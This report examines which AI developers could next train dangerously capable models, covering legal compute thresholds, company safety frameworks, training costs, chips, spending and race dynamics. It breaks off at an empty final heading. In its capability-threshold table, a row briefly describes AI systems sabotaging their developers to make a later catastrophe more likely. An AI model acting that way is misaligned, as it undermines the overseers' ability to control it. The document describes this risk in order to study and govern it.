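# Which AI developers might train a dangerously capable model next, and how competition shapes who gets there

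## The question in 2023 and what counts as dangerously capable

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Few developers can build one, since it takes thousands of specialised chips and a large technical staff. The general ability that lets a model write software or explain chemistry may also let it help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, so governments and safety researchers want to know who will build the next one. Whoever first builds such a model decides, at least for a while, who may use it and how carefully to guard it. Close rivals may push that developer to make these decisions faster and with less care, an effect researchers call "race dynamics".

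The question took its current form in 2023. That March, OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that has learned to predict text and can therefore answer questions, write code and pass exams. Its predecessor had scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. For most of the year, no other developer released a model as capable, and GPT-4 became the reference point for discussing future models. An open letter in March asked laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful, and forecasters asked who would train the next model at least as large.

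### The candidates

Most answers began with OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, lists the same three as examples of frontier companies. Many observers added Meta as a fourth because of its funding and research. Challengers came next. These companies had the money or the chips for a frontier model but did not yet have one, such as xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023.

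Other writers sorted the field by country. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 credited 16 of the previous year's "significant" machine-learning systems to the United States, 8 to the United Kingdom and 3 to China. Of the 22 breakthroughs its committee chose from 2022, 13 came from the United States, 5 from the United Kingdom, 3 from international teams and 1 from China. China led in the number of AI papers and patents, but researchers cited its papers an average of about 2.4 times a year, compared with 6.3 for American papers.

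Counts like these are based on past evidence. Sceptics at the time cited the Soviet Union, whose published physics gave little indication of how quickly it would build a bomb with espionage and full state backing. The country lists also did not specify what the candidates were racing to build. "The next GPT-4" refers to a model's size, but a large model is not necessarily dangerous.

### Training compute

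A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word of an enormous body of text, and the training program shifts the parameters a little whenever the guess is poor. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, curated sets of examples so that it follows instructions and handles specialised tasks. All of this is arithmetic. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total for a model is its training compute. A common rule of thumb is:

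training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction plus four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 secret, but outsiders estimate that its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some sixty times as much. At 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2022 managed in practice, that training would take one chip over 6,000 years and 20,000 chips about four months.

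Total compute matters because it is a decent guide to a model's general ability, though a poor one to any particular danger. Researchers had found "scaling laws", formulas that use a model's compute and training data to predict how well it will guess the next word. Average performance across many practical tasks also rises fairly smoothly with scale. But specific abilities do not rise as smoothly, and the UK government concluded that nobody could reliably say in advance which new abilities a larger model would gain.

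### Compute lines in law

Lawmakers used it anyway, and with some reason: a developer knows its planned compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold lacks the abilities that would make it a systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it. The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is twice the threshold.

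President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above these thresholds had to tell the federal government about their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

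Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. Research that the UK government cited in 2023 suggested that better algorithms roughly halve the compute needed for a given result every year. If that pace held until 2026, a developer could match GPT-4 with an eighth of its compute, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That would be well under the European threshold, though an equally capable model would have exceeded it three years earlier.

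Work after pretraining causes a subtler problem. The European and Californian rules count fine-tuning that the developer carries out, but a model can gain ability in one domain with a small fraction of the original training compute. Better fine-tuning data, tools such as a web browser, or a "scaffold" (software that has a model plan a task and then carry it out step by step) can all do this, and people other than the developer can add them. The training total also leaves out the compute that users use when they run a finished model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives advances in reasoning as a reason for testing more often, since they unlock new abilities without as much training as before.

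### Tested abilities

That document follows the other approach to defining a dangerously capable model, which is to test what the model can do. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set capability thresholds and state what the developer will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. OpenAI deliberately keeps the two approaches separate. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers legal duties and depends on the compute thresholds set in law, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

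OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an ability only if it has a plausible and measurable path to such harm, and the harm was not feasible with the tools of 2021 and would be immediate or impossible to undo. Three abilities qualify: hacking, improving AI itself, and helping with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the two levels for each ability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

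Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such pair of levels. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The table compares that version with the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework.

| Ability | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | One threshold for significant help to people with basic technical training; another for replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon |
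| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | No row in the table that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 |
| AI research | Equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or roughly doubles the pace of AI progress |
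| Sabotage by the AI itself | A research topic without a level | A research topic without a level | Systems with wide access and enough autonomy that they could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely |

"Double the pace" means fitting two years of AI progress into one. Because progress compounds, this is far more than twice a normal year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined factor of 9, so doubling the pace means a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because they may work twice as fast and still wait for the same chips.

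### From a test to a rating

OpenAI starts rating a model with automated tests that serve as proxies for the real danger. Staff decide in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Because an attacker might get around a model's refusals, they test a version that almost never refuses requests and give it the best available tools. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. If the scores leave doubt, staff can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

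The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which uses them and everything else it knows to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report that lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguard against each, and how well each safeguard works. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

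OpenAI's hacking rating for Astra, a model it released in September 2026, illustrates how much judgement goes into deciding what counts as dangerously capable. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused the internal work on the model that did not meet new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff assembled 20 serious ones that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.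 OpenAI judged that these results, "all together", amounted to Critical.

OpenAI weighed the evidence on its safeguards in much the same way. In its tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other layers, such as automatic filters and account monitoring, have to catch the rest. OpenAI concluded that this was enough, but its framework doesn't specify what refusal rate would be sufficient, and the company sets the standard each safeguard must meet.

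Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate internal team criticises it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final judgement. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version leaves out important material. Anthropic also found it too rigid to attach fixed lists of controls to future thresholds, so it now asks what argument a developer would have to make to show that its system is safe.

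### The weak points of a rating

Developers define the capability levels, test their own models and judge the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 edition, objects that the framework gives no details of the capability tests and does not specify the response to Critical models. The missing response mattered because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI appears to have worked out much of that response in August 2026, when a probable Critical model was already in training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

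Thresholds also change. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerned damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The July version concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and depends partly on whether the model can replace scarce experts. The change may be justified (Anthropic wrote in May that the new wording tracks the threat better), but crossings under different versions are hard to compare. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold has also become harder. In February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

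A rating can be based on models that don't exist yet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the current definition of the threshold covers progress that the company observes or expects.

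Two companies' levels are thus not equivalent, even when they cover the same subject, so which levels they have reached doesn't necessarily show who is ahead. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both laboratories, Anthropic would comfortably exceed its threshold, but OpenAI would not meet its fivefold test for Critical. The baselines also differ, since OpenAI measures against 2024 and Anthropic against the pace it would expect without much help from AI.

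What a company must do after its model crosses a capability threshold may depend on its rivals. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than that rival. Anthropic's policy was firmer at first. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that could dramatically accelerate research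 if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant.

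## What it takes to train a frontier model

A developer's risk of being overtaken depends on how many others could train an equally good model, which in turn depends on what training one requires. The inputs are chips, the electricity and buildings needed to run them, data, skilled staff, and the money to pay for the rest. In 2023, chips and know-how were the hardest to get. By late 2026, the world had far more of nearly all these inputs, but the leading labs wanted still more, and one leading lab's annual spending on computing had grown about a hundredfold.

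### The price of a training run

Training compute converts into money in two steps:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × hourly price

The peak is the speed the manufacturer quotes for a chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. It is less than one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The hourly price is what a cloud company charges to rent one chip, so it covers the building, the electricity and the owner's profit.

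For GPT-4, take the usual estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and assume Nvidia's A100 chip, with a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. Then:

2 × 10^25 ÷ (3.12 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 51 million chip-hours

That comes to about $100 million, and a cluster of 25,000 chips would finish in 85 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is consistent with that estimate.

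The rental price understates how hard the job was. If an A100 with its share of servers and cabling cost around $20,000, a cluster of 25,000 cost about half a billion dollars to buy, and hardly anyone who owned that many in one place would rent them to an outside developer for three months.

### A frontier run in 2026

Repeating the calculation for a current model is harder because developers rarely publish their training compute. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers know the figure and could release it right away. The standard numbers come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. When a developer gives too little information for a direct estimate, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, so some of its figures are little better than educated guesses.

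The largest training run Epoch AI has recorded is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4's. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but nobody has published a compute figure for one.

Anthropic's recent models may be much smaller than this. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. Another commenter pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions. Even so, some models that Anthropic counts as having advanced the frontier apparently used no more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Californian law.

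Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor, peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Assuming the same 35% utilisation and price of $2 an hour, the three runs compare as follows.

| Run | Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (A100) | 2 × 10^25 | 51 million | $100 million | 85 days on 25,000 chips |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models (H100) | 10^26 | 80 million | $160 million | 33 days on 100,000 chips |
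| Grok 4 (H100) | 5 × 10^26 | 400 million | $800 million | 84 days on 200,000 chips |

These cost estimates are rough and probably too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same formula to estimate the cost of Chinese training runs, based on a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. They consider pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, Grok 4 would have cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion to train.

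Reinforcement learning pushes the cost towards the upper end of the range. In this stage, which follows pretraining, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Most of the work is generating the attempts one token at a time, which uses a chip's arithmetic capacity poorly, so Denain and Wu assume a much lower utilisation for this stage. If half of Grok 4's operations went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would need about 900 million chip-hours, and the cost would rise from $800 million to $1.8 billion for the same number of FLOP.

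A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer, and many have. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Run lengths cannot keep growing for long, because a developer whose run takes too many months ends up competing with developers who started later with better chips and algorithms. If run lengths stop growing, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in training compute after 2027.

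### Chips

In 2023, chips were the bottleneck. Nvidia had almost the whole market for training hardware, and buyers of its new H100 waited many months for delivery. A developer with enough money to train a model like GPT-4 might still have been unable to get the chips.

Supply has since grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023 but from a far larger base. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. By peak speed, that is enough for about 250 clusters of the size assumed for GPT-4.

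Chips are still scarce because demand has grown at least as fast as supply. *AI's compute wars*, published by Axios (2026), concluded in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. Prices also suggest a shortage. According to the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term capacity, priced well above similar capacity under multi-year contracts. A developer that needs chips immediately therefore pays a premium, and keeps paying it each quarter if it can't commit to a multi-year contract.

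Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which American export controls cut off from the best chips.

### Electricity and data centres

Power was hardly an obstacle to training GPT-4. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws about one kilowatt, 25,000 chips need about 25 megawatts, which a single large data centre could supply in 2023. The run would have used about 51 million kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, that comes to about $4 million, or 4% of the total cost.

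Electricity still costs little compared with chips, but getting enough of it has become a problem. OpenAI's data-centre capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 75 times that of the GPT-4 cluster, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. A gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. By January 2026, the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI. New power stations and grid connections take years, so a developer must commit to sites well before it knows what it will train there.

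That favours developers who can commit very large sums early. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity. Anthropic now also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

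### Data

Training text was plentiful in 2023 and mostly free. Developers copied public web pages, computer code and books, and the copyright lawsuits had only started. Text has since begun to cost developers money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, many times the cost of GPT-4's final training run, to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

The quantity of text is also limited, though the limit is further away than the growth of compute suggests. By a rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 research, a model makes the best use of its compute with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The formula for training compute then becomes 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), or 120 × parameters², so the text a model needs grows only with the square root of its compute. A run of GPT-4's size needs about 8 trillion tokens, and one of Grok 4's size, with 25 times the compute, needs about 41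 trillion.

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the total stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens. Using all of it once, at the same ratio, would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 54 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach this level around the start of 2028. Much of the stock is repetitive or worthless, so good text will run short sooner. But developers can reuse the best text, generate more with models, or shift effort to reinforcement learning, which depends more on problems with checkable answers than on text. Most of these remedies take compute, so a shortage of chips holds a developer back more than a shortage of data.

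### Skilled staff

By 2023, only a few groups had trained a model on tens of thousands of chips. They had learned which small experiments predict how a large run will turn out, and how to keep a large run going when some part of the cluster fails every few hours. Little of this was in published papers. This expertise was scarce but not expensive by later standards. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI expected to spend $89 million on staff in 2022, about a fifth of what it expected to spend on computing and data.

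More companies now have people with experience training frontier models, because researchers have moved between laboratories and founded new ones. But the best researchers have still become more expensive to hire. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million each, about what GPT-4 cost to train.

AI is starting to take over some of the work. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are models that write and run software, and *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of that use had recently been doubling roughly every month. If that growth continues, developers will need more chips to run agents that do part of the work staff do now, and those with the best models will also have the best agents.

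### Everything besides the final run

The formula estimates the cost of one successful training run. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic training data, and trains models that fail or are never released. Denain and Wu measured how much this work adds to the cost at three companies by comparing what each spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for its released models.

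| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final training runs than OpenAI did, and Z.ai's share was only slightly larger than OpenAI's. One would expect larger shares from both, since they can watch what works at the frontier and skip the failed experiments. But Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion, because they have only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars. Most of MiniMax's difference comes from a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million.

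These shares are of spending. The final run's share of the FLOP would be higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. The ratio was probably different for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. The company expected to spend $416 million on computing and data that year, and a $100 million training run would have been about a quarter of that.

Serving customers is another large cost, though Anthropic spends less on it than on research. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that spending went to research and development, and less than a third went to running Claude for customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic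 therefore spent more on research compute in those six months than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI, working from press reports, attributed to its training in all of 2025.

### What the leading labs spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). At that quarterly rate, it would spend close to $40 billion in a year, about 90 times the 2023 figure. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

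OpenAI started from a higher base and still spends more. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is 120 times the $416 million it spent in 2022, or growth of a little over threefold a year, in line with You's estimate.

Epoch AI's figures cover a company's running costs, chiefly what it pays cloud companies to rent chips, and leave out the upfront cost of building a data centre. Each total includes both research and serving customers. Epoch AI draws on company disclosures, executives' statements and press reports, grades each as "confident" or "likely", and warns against treating any single figure as completely reliable. For instance, its 2022 figure for OpenAI is a projection obtained by a news outlet, and it combines data and computing costs.

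Anthropic's latest figure is firmer because the company reported spending $9.9 billion for the quarter in its stock-market listing documents. Multiplying that by four to estimate a year's spending is less reliable. Half of the quarter's bill was for short-term capacity at high prices, so the dollar figure overstates how much computing Anthropic received. But if spending keeps growing, the next twelve months will cost more than $40 billion.

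The final training run costs little compared with these sums. Anthropic spends $9.9 billion a quarter, so the $160 million in the table is about a day and a half of its spending. Even if all 10^26 operations ran at only 10% utilisation, the run would cost about five days' spending.

### Who can pay

Investors have so far supplied the money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. But the company has also promised to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of the total to be spent before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Its cash covers less than a third of that $448 billion, and customers or new investors must provide the rest. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion.

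Analysts disagree about whether this can last. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on compute growth. Suppliers help fund their customers' purchases. For example, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and up to $20 billion more, in the same deal that brought Amazon $100 billion of orders. Rubio-Licht is more doubtful, noting that Anthropic's chip contracts run for years, while most of its customers pay by use and could leave.

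An accounting rule probably explains much of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Under the rule, a rising share price increases what the company owes on notes convertible into shares. Mowshowitz traces the loss in the first half mainly to this effect, and Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that period. Rubio-Licht also blames computing costs for most of the third-quarter loss, but that is hard to reconcile with a computing bill of $9.9 billion and revenue of $17 billion. The commitments, which assume years of further growth, are therefore a greater danger than current losses.

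In 2023, a frontier training run cost about $100 million, and a year of computing for a company attempting one cost perhaps $500 million. Anthropic cited a figure of $1 billion over 18 months in its pitch to investors that spring. Hundreds of companies could have found that much money, but probably only about a dozen also had the chips and the people. These were the American and Chinese technology giants and the start-ups backed by them or by a few rich investors. Only two or three trained a model with anything near 10^25 FLOP that year. According to the Longterm Wiki, 12 organisations have now exceeded that amount.

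Few developers can afford to keep up with the leaders. Epoch AI compares the compute of five top developers, which are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All are American companies or belong to one, and it is hard to name a sixth that could spend $40 billion a year on computing for AI without a government or a technology giant behind it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

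Dozens of companies and most governments of rich countries could now pay for a final training run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs $160 million, little more than GPT-4's did. But they would also need to know what to train, on what data and by which methods, and the leading labs spend most of their multibillion-dollar budgets finding that out.

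## The leading labs and the order in which they crossed danger thresholds

The five developers whose compute Epoch AI compares were all already candidates in 2023 to train a dangerously capable model. One explanation is that leading labs can use the revenue from a good model to train the next one. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the leaders would soon be too far ahead for others to catch up. The same labs still lead, but they have repeatedly overtaken one another. When one of them released a model with a dangerous new ability, a rival usually matched it within two months.

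### How a lead pays for itself

A company that uses AI to write software will pay more for a model that completes the work, so a developer with a better model soon earns more. According to Fortune, Anthropic told investors in August 2025 that its 2026 revenue might reach $26 billion. It took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Investors then pay for the revenue they expect later. In April 2023, AIwire (2023) reported that Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion and had found only half of it. In May 2026, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). It had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, seven weeks earlier. The model wasn't the only reason for the higher valuation, since Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast, but the valuation and the revenue growth both came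 from having better models than before.

The developer spends this money on chips and staff. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments. A developer that can afford to try a hundred ideas will find improvements that a rival with the budget for ten will miss.

AI also does some of the research. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and analyse its test results, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. How much this helps a leading lab depends on who else can use the model. A developer that sells its best model to everyone also sells it to engineers at competing labs, so it gains more if it first uses the model only internally for a few months.

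Even a cycle that works perfectly may only preserve a lead. Suppose a leader spends twice as much on compute as its follower. If both quadruple their spending every year, the ratio stays at two. If the leader only triples its spending while the follower quadruples its own (roughly the growth rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively), the ratio shrinks by a quarter each year and the follower catches up in about two years and five months.

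### What breaks the cycle

Employees can leave a lab and take what they know with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI in 2021, and within about two years they had trained one of the largest models in the world. Both companies are based in California, where such moves are hard to prevent because state law voids most agreements that bar employees from joining or founding a competitor.

When a lab publishes a method, its competitors can use it too. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI built its GPT series on it and by 2023 had a better model than Google. The leading labs now publish much less about their best models, so competitors can learn less from their papers.

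A developer can also fall behind by spending its compute on the wrong thing. In the late 2010s DeepMind set the record for training compute with AlphaGo and related systems, which play the board game Go. OpenAI worked on games too, but then concentrated on language models, which customers turned out to want. DeepMind had the money and staff to do the same, but took several years to catch up.

A cloud company makes money from any lab that rents its servers, so it has a reason to keep several labs in business. Microsoft has funded OpenAI since 2019, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power while competing with it. Some of a leading lab's revenue therefore goes to companies that use it to support the lab's rivals.

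### The evidence in 2023

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) tried to measure which companies were ahead. They began with the 25 companies that had contributed most to highly cited papers and notable AI systems, and dropped two that owed their place to a single outlier. From OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, they collected 66,175 AI papers published between 2010 and June 2023. To avoid favouring old papers, they counted only citations from a paper's year of publication and the next three years.

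They also used a database of estimated training compute to identify the ten companies with the largest publicly announced runs, and built a new dataset of technical innovations. For the dataset, they listed the techniques in a survey of large language models, traced each to the paper that introduced it, and checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models used it.

Different labs led on different measures. Google and Microsoft had published the most papers and received the most citations in total. OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per paper. Google's AI labs other than DeepMind, which the study counted separately, had produced the innovations used most often in large models, about three times as often as OpenAI's. OpenAI had the largest training run.

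Most Chinese companies lagged on citations, though SenseTime had 37 per author, more than Microsoft's 26 and not far below DeepMind's 47. Cottier and colleagues warned that much Chinese work never appears in the venues OpenAlex covers. Tencent, for example, had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google.

The compute figures have aged best. Google's largest run had grown about 10 million-fold in 11 years, or a little over fourfold a year. OpenAI's had grown a million-fold in six years, which is tenfold a year. That is how a company founded in 2015 overtook one that had led for most of the decade. Anthropic was rising even faster. It was too young to appear in the publication data at all, but its Claude 2 was the third-largest training run on record:

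| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | GPT-4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 |

A gap in compute converts roughly into time:

lag in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, so PaLM 2's 2.9-fold gap corresponds to about eight months and Claude 2's fivefold gap to a year. Both companies closed the gap slightly faster than that. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023 and in December announced Gemini Ultra, which beat GPT-4 on most of the tests that Google published. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and matched GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. OpenAI's lead, which many people in 2023 thought was large, lasted about a year from GPT-4's release.

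Compute wasn't a perfect guide either. Meta was close to the leading labs in citations and had the resources to match the largest training runs, but its own runs had never used more than a sixth of the record compute at the time. Judging by its models since, it has not closed that gap.

### Too far ahead to catch

In its spring 2023 fundraising deck, Anthropic described a planned model that would require on the order of 10^25 FLOP. It wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The argument relies on the cycle described above, which AI-assisted research would accelerate. If each model shortens the work on the next, a six-month lead in 2026 could soon become a lead of several years in ability.

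There were good reasons to doubt this claim at the time. Anthropic was raising money, and investors in a small company want to hear that the winners will gain a permanent advantage. OpenAI had also just overtaken Google, which had better funding and had invented much of the technology. A memo by a Google researcher, leaked that May, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, since outsiders were improving open-weight models quickly and for very little money. People worried about AI safety had a different objection, that developers who believe a few months will decide the contest forever have a strong reason to hurry, whether or not the belief is true.

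The forecast concerns the cycles after 2026, so nobody can yet tell whether it is right. But the mechanism should already have been widening the gaps, and the gaps in ability haven't widened. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in July 2026 that the newest open-weight models hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The gaps among the leading labs are even shorter, and their order keeps changing.

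The forecast looks much better when judged by funding, since only a handful of companies can still afford to compete for first place. If AI-assisted research begins to compound, those companies are the ones in a position to benefit.

### The crossings in date order

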